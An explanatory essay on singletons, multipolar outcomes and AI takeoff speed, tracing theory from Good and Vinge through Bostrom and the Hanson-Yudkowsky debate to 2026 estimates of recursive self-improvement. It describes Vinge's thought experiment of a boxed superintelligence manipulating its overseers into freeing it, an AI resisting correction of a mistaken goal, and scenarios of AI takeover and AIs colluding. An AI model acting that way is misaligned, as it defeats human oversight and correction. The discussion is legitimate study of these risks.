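# Singleton and multipolar outcomes in the theory behind the early debate on open AI

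## The 2015 debate on open AI and the theory before it

A singleton and a multipolar outcome are two forms that world order might take once machines surpass people in general intelligence. In a singleton, one decision-making agency holds power at the highest level and can prevent threats to its supremacy. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers remain and none can overrule the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" in this sense in the early 2000s. The choice between the two outcomes became a practical question in December 2015, when OpenAI, a new laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges, announced that it meant to spread AI widely.

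The laboratory was OpenAI. In its announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit research company that would encourage its staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs were the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They and other donors, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed the billion dollars, though the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Its stated aim was to have AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reprinted the next day.

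In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk, one of the founders, also said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and objected that the plan suited a world in which AI improves slowly and stays easy to control.

That disagreement rests on three questions. The first is how fast AI will improve once it nears the human level. A laboratory a year behind the leader could still compete if the improvement took decades, but not if it took days. The second is whether one project will pull away from the rest, or discoveries will spread between firms and countries fast enough to keep them roughly level. The third is whether several powerful AIs, if they exist, will restrain one another. Answering one question does not settle the others. For instance,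 growth could be very fast and still spread across the whole economy, and AIs of equal strength could stay equal without doing people any good. By 2015 a small group of writers had been working on these questions for years, and their oldest ideas dated from the first decade or so of electronic computing.

### Good, Vinge and the runaway machine

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, lists a 1951 text in which the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon surpass human powers and eventually take control. Later writers took up an explanation of how this might happen from I. J. Good, the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good sketched the idea in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965.

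Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

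The passage has since become a standard text for people who worry about AI, so it is surprising that Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI.

Three ideas in the later debate come from Good's argument. *Superintelligence* is the usual modern word for his "ultraintelligence": a mind, in practice nearly always a machine, that far exceeds human beings in all areas rather than at a single task. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in his argument, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make improvements. Most progress in software lacks this property, since a program that gets better at translating French does not also get better at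 writing translation programs. An *intelligence explosion* is what follows if the loop runs quickly and keeps running. Good's passage contains no quantities, so it leaves open how much each machine would improve on the last and how long each round would take. He also wrote of "the first" machine without asking who would own it or how far behind the second would be.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the paper, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people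 and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought existing models of the future would stop working after that event, and he called the break a "singularity", a word he borrowed from John von Neumann.

Vinge went further than Good on competition and control. He wrote that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against building such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first. To show why locking the machine up would fail, he asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He thought built-in rules would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would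 make the machine less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind.

Good's condition about docility and Vinge's prisoner both concern what later writers call the *control problem*, the problem of designing an AI that does what its designers intend. The problem can arise even when neither the machine nor its owner is malicious. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directed a driver over a cliff after skilled engineers had refined it for years. Google can correct a map, but a system more capable than its makers might have reason to prevent them from correcting it if it pursued a mistaken goal.

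### Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, approached the subject as a question of world order. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed the note in 2006. Only part of the note concerns AI. Bostrom also names molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and devices atom by atom, as a breakthrough that might give one agency a decisive lead over everyone else. He mentions "uploads", human minds transferred to a computer, and imagines one that becomes superintelligent and dominates the world.

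Uploads matter much more in the work of Robin Hanson, an American economist who expected the great change to come through *brain emulation*. Engineers would copy the structure of a particular person's brain in enough detail that a computer running the copy would behave as that person would. They could do this without understanding how intelligence works. Once the first emulation, or "em", was running, its owner could duplicate it for the price of more hardware, and the number of people would no longer limit the supply of skilled labour.

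Hanson expected a change on this scale because of economic history. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reports Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth therefore became almost 250 times faster with farming, and more than 140 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Like Good, Hanson foresaw extremely rapid growth, but he expected it in the economy as a whole rather than in a machine and its successors.

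Eliezer Yudkowsky's view was closer to Good's. He was an AI theorist and the driving force behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote an essay with a simple numerical model of recursive self-improvement. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. AIs running on those computers then take over the work. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed in the model rises without limit within that time. By 2008 Yudkowsky had distanced himself from this model. He thought it naive to extend a hardware trend indefinitely, and he expected better software to drive an intelligence explosion more than faster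 chips would.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter in November and December 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Their main subject was "foom" (from the sound of something taking off), a scenario in which an AI improves its own capabilities very quickly and leaves the rest of the world behind. According to LessWrong, an online forum for these topics, they debated again on stage in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts, a transcript of the stage debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

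In autumn 2013, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reviewed all 730 pages of the debate in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought it fairly likely that computers would transform human life within a century or so. They disagreed about whether a single AI could, in weeks or perhaps hours, become capable enough to take over the world. Hanson thought this quite unlikely, while Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely unless another disaster ended civilisation first.

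Häggström attributed much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky to their different habits of reasoning. Hanson extended trends in past data, while Yudkowsky looked for mechanisms and worked out what they would produce in combination, even where nothing similar had happened before. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky. As a statistician, he thought Hanson's growth series, with only a handful of jumps, was too short to support a forecast. But he was also uneasy about some of Yudkowsky's reasoning and did not claim to know who was right. Hanson and Yudkowsky never reached agreement, which troubled them both. They knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's estimates must end up with the same estimate.

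### *Superintelligence* and the paper on openness

Häggström remarked in the same review that mainstream discussion almost entirely ignored both men. Bostrom's book brought their questions to many more readers the next year. A notice from the Oxford Martin School (2014) gave the book's central comparison: people now largely decide what becomes of many other animals, and a machine superintelligence could one day decide what becomes of people. People have one advantage in that they make the first move.

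Bostrom avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had gathered too many meanings and too much utopian feeling, and kept Good's "intelligence explosion". He also did not base his argument on growth curves like Hanson's, or on any particular date. He observed that since the 1940s forecasters had kept predicting human-level AI in about twenty years. He used "takeoff", a term already current in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it.

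None of these writers had such a machine to study, so they argued from analogy, economic history and the logic of Good's loop. In his 2014 survey of game-playing programs, Bostrom put the best Go programs at the level of a very strong amateur. OpenAI described the AI systems of the day as "impressive but narrow" in its announcement.

It also barely addressed whether a laboratory should publish its work. Bostrom (2016) took up that question soon after OpenAI's launch in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which first appeared as a technical report of his institute. He wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question, and the paper still included that statement when the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. In August 2016, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described the paper, OpenAI's announcement and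 Alexander's post as parts of a year-long discussion, and noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed.

Bostrom used "openness" to mean, unless he said otherwise, releasing all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He treated it as a matter of degree. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their research at conferences and gave away some of their software, so OpenAI was joining a fairly open field. He wrote that a laboratory could go much further and put always-on webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow management meetings. It could also be open selectively, for example by publishing its safety methods and goals but not its code. His definition does not mention releasing a trained model's parameters, or "open weights", which much of the debate is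 now about.

Bostrom considered a second problem alongside the control problem when he assessed the long-term effects of openness. The *political problem* is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good. A laboratory could solve the control problem completely and make no progress on the political problem, because an AI that perfectly obeys its owner gives that owner more power, whoever the owner is.

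## What a singleton is

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. In his 2005 note, the one member is the agency at the top of the world order. It has the power to prevent threats to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code and could check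 who else did, the holdouts would gain by joining, and the code might spread to everyone. It would have to be detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

A singleton need not be oppressive, or even visible. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise goes unnoticed by the people who live under it. These people could pursue their own conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and vote on what the singleton does. In an encyclopedia entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out.

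### Four borderline cases

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it was not a singleton. It could not tax the Soviet Union or redraw its borders, and it did not stop the Soviet programme that ended its monopoly. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Perhaps it could have made itself a singleton by force. If so, it had a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, but a country can have such a lead and decline to use it.

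A firm with a market monopoly is even further from being a singleton. Even if one company sold all the world's AI, governments could tax it, break it up or seize it. Carl Shulman made this point about leading brain emulation firms in his guest posts for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He thought an American or Chinese president who understood the situation would very probably nationalise such a firm. To become a singleton, the company would have to be able to defeat every government that tried to control it.

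If several AIs with different goals sign a treaty but each can withdraw whenever it likes, the world remains multipolar. If the treaty binds them, they act as one agency at the highest level, and the world has a singleton even though no single AI dominates it. Yudkowsky mentioned that the parties could make such agreements binding by inspecting one another's source code or monitoring one another continuously. He did not expect people to benefit automatically, because AI projects with no regard for human values might trade improvements, compromise with one another, take off together and "eat the biosphere".

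Bostrom explicitly says that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach, because the colonies could threaten its supremacy. Colonies too far away to affect Earth would not disqualify it, so the universe could contain many singletons, each out of contact with the rest.

Colonies between those extremes can do harm but are too distant to police. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes putting a superintelligent enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. Each enforcer would keep decisive power over its colony, but would use that power only to protect property rights and to prevent the destruction of the universe or suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any probe from leaving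 without a copy of itself on board. This network would presumably be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even with no central government giving it daily orders, because every part would act on the same code.

### One authority, one AI, one small group

A singleton can exist without AI, as Bostrom's world republic would, or it might rely on many AI systems. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that designers of AI reasoning should borrow from effective human groups, which have hierarchy, division of labour and structured disagreement. A society of AIs built this way could still answer to one authority. Conversely, there is no singleton if the world's most capable AI belongs to a government with powerful rivals abroad. Many people nevertheless use "singleton" to mean one all-powerful AI. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), for example, contrasts a future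 in which one AI, "the singleton", controls everything with a future of many AIs of roughly equal power, and adds that until recently most discussion assumed the single AI.

People also confuse a singleton with a small group capturing the future, so that the group's preferences shape what happens to everyone else. The combinations below show that one can occur without the other.

| World | Singleton? | One dominant AI? | Captured by a small group? |
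|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic with many AIs | Yes | No | No |
| World dictatorship with many AIs that obey the ruling family | Yes | No | Yes |
| One superintelligent machine that enforces laws on which everyone votes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three companies that share out the world, each with its own AI and none able to overrule the others | No | No | Yes |
| Many states and firms with comparable AIs, all answerable to the public | No | No | No |

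Musk's argument for OpenAI was about capture. He told Levy that if everyone has AI powers, no one person or small group can have "AI superpower". In his paper on openness, Bostrom agrees that openness would make capture less likely. He lists a lower chance of a singleton as a separate effect, and points out that a person could oppose capture and still want a singleton.

His main reason is that at some stage of technology attack may become much easier than defence. He imagines that engineering a microorganism that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent powers, somebody would eventually release it, whether by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to end the world. The danger grows with the number of actors. If each of 100 actors independently had a 1 per cent chance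 of releasing the organism in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 63 per cent. Bostrom also fears that, without global coordination, nobody could stop the owners of digital workers from multiplying them until the workers' welfare suffered.

Someone persuaded by this would want a world republic, a single authority that represents everybody. For that person, openness helps by making a tyranny less likely, but it also makes the republic less likely. In practice, it may be hard to have such a republic without some risk of tyranny, because anyone who seized control of a singleton from within would have no outside power to fear.

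### The singleton hypothesis

The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question, but thought it more likely true than not. He began by noting that human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international institutions. If that trend continues, it ends in a single authority.

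Hanson later made a similar prediction in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that much stronger global governance is likely over the coming centuries, because organisations have kept growing in size and scope and few people want government on a smaller scale. But the trend has often reversed. Several empires broke up in the twentieth century, and the United Nations now has nearly four times as many members as at its founding. The final step to a world authority also differs from the earlier ones, because states and alliances grew partly to hold their own against others, and a world authority would have no rival to unite its members.

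Bostrom's next premise is that new technologies could make central rule easier. He names better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI. He adds that cryptography might have the opposite effect. As more of life and business moves online, encryption could hide it from an authority that depends on strong central control. Hanson gave a reason to doubt how much protection this offers in a 1999 essay, which he excerpted during his debate with Yudkowsky. He was discussing people who hope to keep separate digital identities for different relationships, and thought employers would insist on knowing more and any small leak could connect the identities. Cryptography would not prevent a singleton that arose because everyone had come to share the same values.

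A singleton could also come from a technological breakthrough. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security. This route is the quickest and the most disputed, because a project would have to gain such a lead, keep it long enough to act, and choose to use it.

Finally, people might come to want a singleton if the problems that only it could solve grew worse. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Yet neither body could tax its members or disarm them against their will, so neither was close to a singleton. States may also prefer to solve one problem at a time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous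 AI development. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case for monitoring and enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. Such an agreement would need real power over one technology, but it could leave taxes, borders and most military matters to the states.

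The hypothesis has no deadline, so a singleton's stability matters a great deal. Bostrom thought that one might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. If a singleton has a 5 per cent chance of forming in any century and never dissolves, the chance that the world still lacks one after a hundred centuries is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

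But independent space colonies could be just as permanent, since no government could bring them back under its control once they had spread far enough. Hanson therefore expects a strong world government to be tempted to ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit. A single group of colonists that escaped and kept expanding could undo all the government's earlier successes. Whether the hypothesis is true may depend on whether a lasting singleton forms before any colonists spread beyond its reach.

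### The case for a singleton and the danger of one

Bostrom listed four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even without a war, and future weapons could make them fatal to humanity. A state, a small group or one person might get a decisive technology first and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. That winner might well become a singleton, but Bostrom argued that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Evolution might favour ways of life that nobody would choose, and a singleton could change which ways of life succeed. The fourth problem is a race to colonise space that would "burn up our cosmic commons", an idea he took from a model by Hanson.

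In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) set out to apply economic theory to the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch new probes, or "seeds". Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey on average, each colony at the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, has an average of N/A successors.

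If N/A were greater than one, some colonists could launch earlier or send their seeds further, accept fewer survivors, and still pull ahead of the rest. In the long run, the colonists at the frontier are those who have given up their entire surplus for speed. N/A is then exactly one, and only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

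Bostrom cited the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton, but its assumptions are more specific. It assumes that colonists' values are varied or changeable enough, that colonists are independent enough to act on those values, and that selection has enough time to determine who leads. Hanson also thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and a singleton would face the same difficulty. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the behaviour of future colonists depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

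Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that well-meaning colonists need not lose the race to colonize space. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts do and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Their probes would need a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion and leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

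Even that would eventually be fatal in an endless race, but the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited region within reach. Hanson agreed in the comments that patient colonists could keep a large share, though he thought it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman's argument greatly weakens the fear that Locusts would take everything. Some waste would remain, because the Eudaimonians would also use up resources to travel faster while the race lasted.

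The main argument against a singleton is that its failure would harm everyone. Bostrom wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." When an individual state goes bad, other states limit the damage. A country that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Some of its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and more successful neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and if it is also permanent, no later generation can correct the mistake. A good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it as insurance. Bostrom added that some singletons would bring costly bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous, as could trying to prevent one.

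The plan for an enforcer on every probe has the same weakness. Forethought concedes that identical enforcers would share any bug, and that each would have decisive power over its colony. Different designs would protect against a common failure, but each added design would make it more likely that at least one is flawed and lets a colony endanger all the others. The plan could also lock in a bad set of rules. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would keep to their narrow code.

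### The dispute of 2008

In late November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a singleton was desirable. Yudkowsky had described a race in which one state gets working brain emulations a day before its rivals, and the emulations speed up their own research within hours. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson replied that every major technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any of them as a war. A group that believes it is in a total war will not share technology or tolerate much dissent, and its rivals may then have to behave the same way, so the belief can make itself true. Hanson asked people not to describe new technologies as wars without good reason, and recalled the many wasteful government projects that officials had justified as races their region had to win.

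Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He used "winner-take-all" to describe a technology that tends to leave somebody with the option of becoming a singleton, without urging anyone to take that option. He could not understand Hanson's aversion to singletons, because to him "the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent". He argued that powers able to attack one another would spend huge resources on defence and deterrence and race to burn the cosmic commons. Worse, a sadist could own a vast population of captive minds, torture them in private and defend his star system against rescuers.

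This is a good argument for some rules that apply everywhere, but a weaker one for a singleton. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a satisfactory future needs, "if not a singleton", certain stable global properties. The argument also doesn't show that the rules should come from one AI with a sudden lead. If AI improved too slowly for that, his own fallback was a constitutional system that emulated people would set up and control by majority vote. The sadist is a problem for both sides, since he might control the singleton, and then nobody would be left to attempt a rescue.

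In the comments Hanson granted that people might well want a singleton "if we could choose the sort we wanted", but he feared the total war that creating one might require. He thought that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world sounded like declaring war on everyone else. Yudkowsky protested that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, though the ant might, and that someone who announces such a plan and underestimates the ant could get badly hurt.

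Hanson's warning holds even if Yudkowsky was wrong about how fast AI would improve. A project that says it plans a takeover could provoke a serious conflict even in a world where no AI can easily take over. But the warning is about how a singleton is reached, so it does not address Yudkowsky's complaint about a world without one.

Two weeks later Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If they could not make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He would then look for advice and make no sudden moves. He approved of Yudkowsky's work on plans for such a situation, and objected only that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect other important futures. By this point they disagreed less about whether a good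 singleton would be welcome than about how likely any one project was to get the chance to create one.

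## How fast AI might improve itself

A project's chance of creating a singleton depends largely on how fast its AI could improve. The fourth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses this speed and sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Over decades, governments could pass laws and replace the ones that failed. Over some months, people could react, but probably only with the institutions they already had. In a takeoff of a few days, almost everything would depend on what they had prepared beforehand.

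### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, with skilled effort counting for more than unskilled. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to increase the system's intelligence further. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it is useful for separating two questions that people easily confuse: whether more effort will go into AI, and whether a given amount of effort will still achieve as much as before.

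At first, all the effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff and from the rest of the world, which supplies chips, software and published ideas. As the system learns to do research, it adds effort of its own. Bostrom used the term *crossover* for the point after which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself.

Suppose that recalcitrance has a constant value R, that people supply a constant effort E, and that the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence I. Then

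dI/dt = (E + cI) / R

where c is the effort per unit of intelligence. While I is small, E dominates and intelligence rises in nearly a straight line. Crossover comes when cI equals E. Well beyond that point E hardly matters, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c/R)I. This is exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles every 0.69 × R/c units of time.

Exponential growth need not be fast in Bostrom's sense. A system that gains 10 per cent a month takes about six years to improve a thousandfold, while one that gains 10 per cent an hour takes three days. Both follow the same equation with different values of c/R.

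Bostrom therefore needed reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. One was a *hardware overhang*. If the right software arrives late, the world may already have enough computers to run it at great speed, or in a huge number of copies, as soon as it works. Another was a *content overhang*, the store of books and web pages that a system could absorb quickly once it could read with understanding. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a dull person and a genius looks large to people but may be tiny on a scale from mice to superintelligence. A system might cross that gap before anyone had adjusted to the idea.

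Language models learned from the internet's text while still well below human level, so they had already used up much of the content overhang by the time they became good researchers. More of the hardware overhang remains, because the computers that train a large model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lays out the steps that Bostrom's argument seems to need. Recalcitrance has to fall or stay level as AI approaches the human level, while people put more effort into improving it. The system then reaches crossover within minutes to years. After that, its own effort grows faster and faster, and recalcitrance must not rise much before superintelligence. The post's author doubted that the argument holds. The step to crossover looks especially weak, because people often put much more effort into a promising project,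 but the project rarely outproduces the rest of the world in everything it needs, such as computer chips.

### What reinvested intelligence earns

Recalcitrance could also change during the takeoff, which was Yudkowsky's main subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a mind gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and whether that return is large enough to sustain the next round of improvement. The evidence he considered included the evolution of the human brain, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. He didn't claim to have an answer. He wanted each side in the debate to write down its curve of returns so that it could be tested against historical evidence.

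A simple equation shows what depends on the answer:

dI/dt = I^k

If the system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance is proportional to I^(1−k), where I is the system's intelligence, Bostrom's equation makes dI/dt proportional to I^k. Recalcitrance is constant when k is 1. Each step is harder than the last when k is below 1, and easier when k is above 1. If intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 100 per cent a year, then after t years I = e^t for k = 1, and I = [1 + (1−k)t]^(1/(1−k)) otherwise. The table gives the results for this starting rate.

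| k | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Unbounded |
| 2 | Unbounded | – | – |

With k at 0.5, the system keeps improving, but its growth rate falls to about 17 per cent by the tenth year. With k at 1, the rate stays constant. With any k above 1, the rate keeps rising, and intelligence becomes infinite after 1/(k−1) years. No machine can be infinitely intelligent, so in practice growth would accelerate until it reached a limit not included in the equation, such as energy or hardware. Yudkowsky's teenage model, in which AIs double their speed at ever shorter intervals, has k equal to 2.

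Systems with k = 1 and k = 1.1 are hard to tell apart for a long time. After one year they differ by 5 or 6 per cent, too little to detect with today's measures of AI ability, but by year ten growth has become unlimited for k = 1.1 and is still finite for k = 1. The value of k can also change over time. Returns might be high while a system is making the easy improvements and low once those are done.

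### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson reads economic history as long periods of exponential growth (k = 1), separated by jumps to a higher rate. If the next jump cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks, as his figures suggest, the world economy would grow about a thousandfold in 20 weeks. Over a year it would double 26 times and become about 67 million times larger.

Applied to output, Bostrom's durations make this a moderate takeoff towards the fast end, but one spread across the whole economy. Digital workers would earn the money to pay for more digital workers and for the factories and power stations that keep them running, and no single machine would have to be good at improving itself. Growth rates alone don't show whether growth would spread this way, because that depends on trade and copying.

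The forecast rests on the short series that Häggström criticised, and it also requires the whole physical economy to keep up. People would have to build mines and power stations in weeks rather than years. Software faces no such delay, which is one reason most recent work on takeoff speed has concentrated on AI research itself.

### Estimating the returns to AI research

Economists have turned Yudkowsky's question into one they can try to answer with data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They ask by what percentage new improvements arrive faster when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher. This elasticity plays the same role as k. If it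 is below 1, progress gradually slows towards a halt unless people add more researchers or chips. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without these additions.

Better algorithms use up ideas, which usually makes the next discovery harder to find, but they also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. Economists have found that the first effect alone leaves the elasticity well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar results for software from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought. An explosion in software would therefore have to come from the second effect.

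To estimate whether AI's self-improvement would accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1. The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while laboratories have roughly tripled their research staff and chips, so the return is about 1. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. It is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much more research a laboratory gets done for each extra point on the index. This has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

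The third number is nearly unknown. Engineers at Anthropic told the company that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. If so, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also think the value of a point has been rising.

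Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when one counts every part of training. With his figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent estimate exceeds it. If the engineers were only twice as productive, each point would be worth 4 per cent, which is below the threshold with either figure for algorithmic improvement. As of September 2026, the available data were not enough to tell whether AI research was above or below the threshold.

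The same work includes a slower loop that resembles Hanson's. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. This loop could make growth self-sustaining even if software research alone could not.

The strongest reason to doubt a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If automated researchers became plentiful, they would have to share the same chips. How much this would slow them down depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how laboratories respond to changing prices, but their findings were inconclusive.

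Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress depends on chips in a different way. They estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, a burst of good ideas will achieve little until somebody builds the data centres to use them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

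Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model takes two procedures that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, then stays the same until somebody improves the other procedure. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result.

### Measured speed-ups

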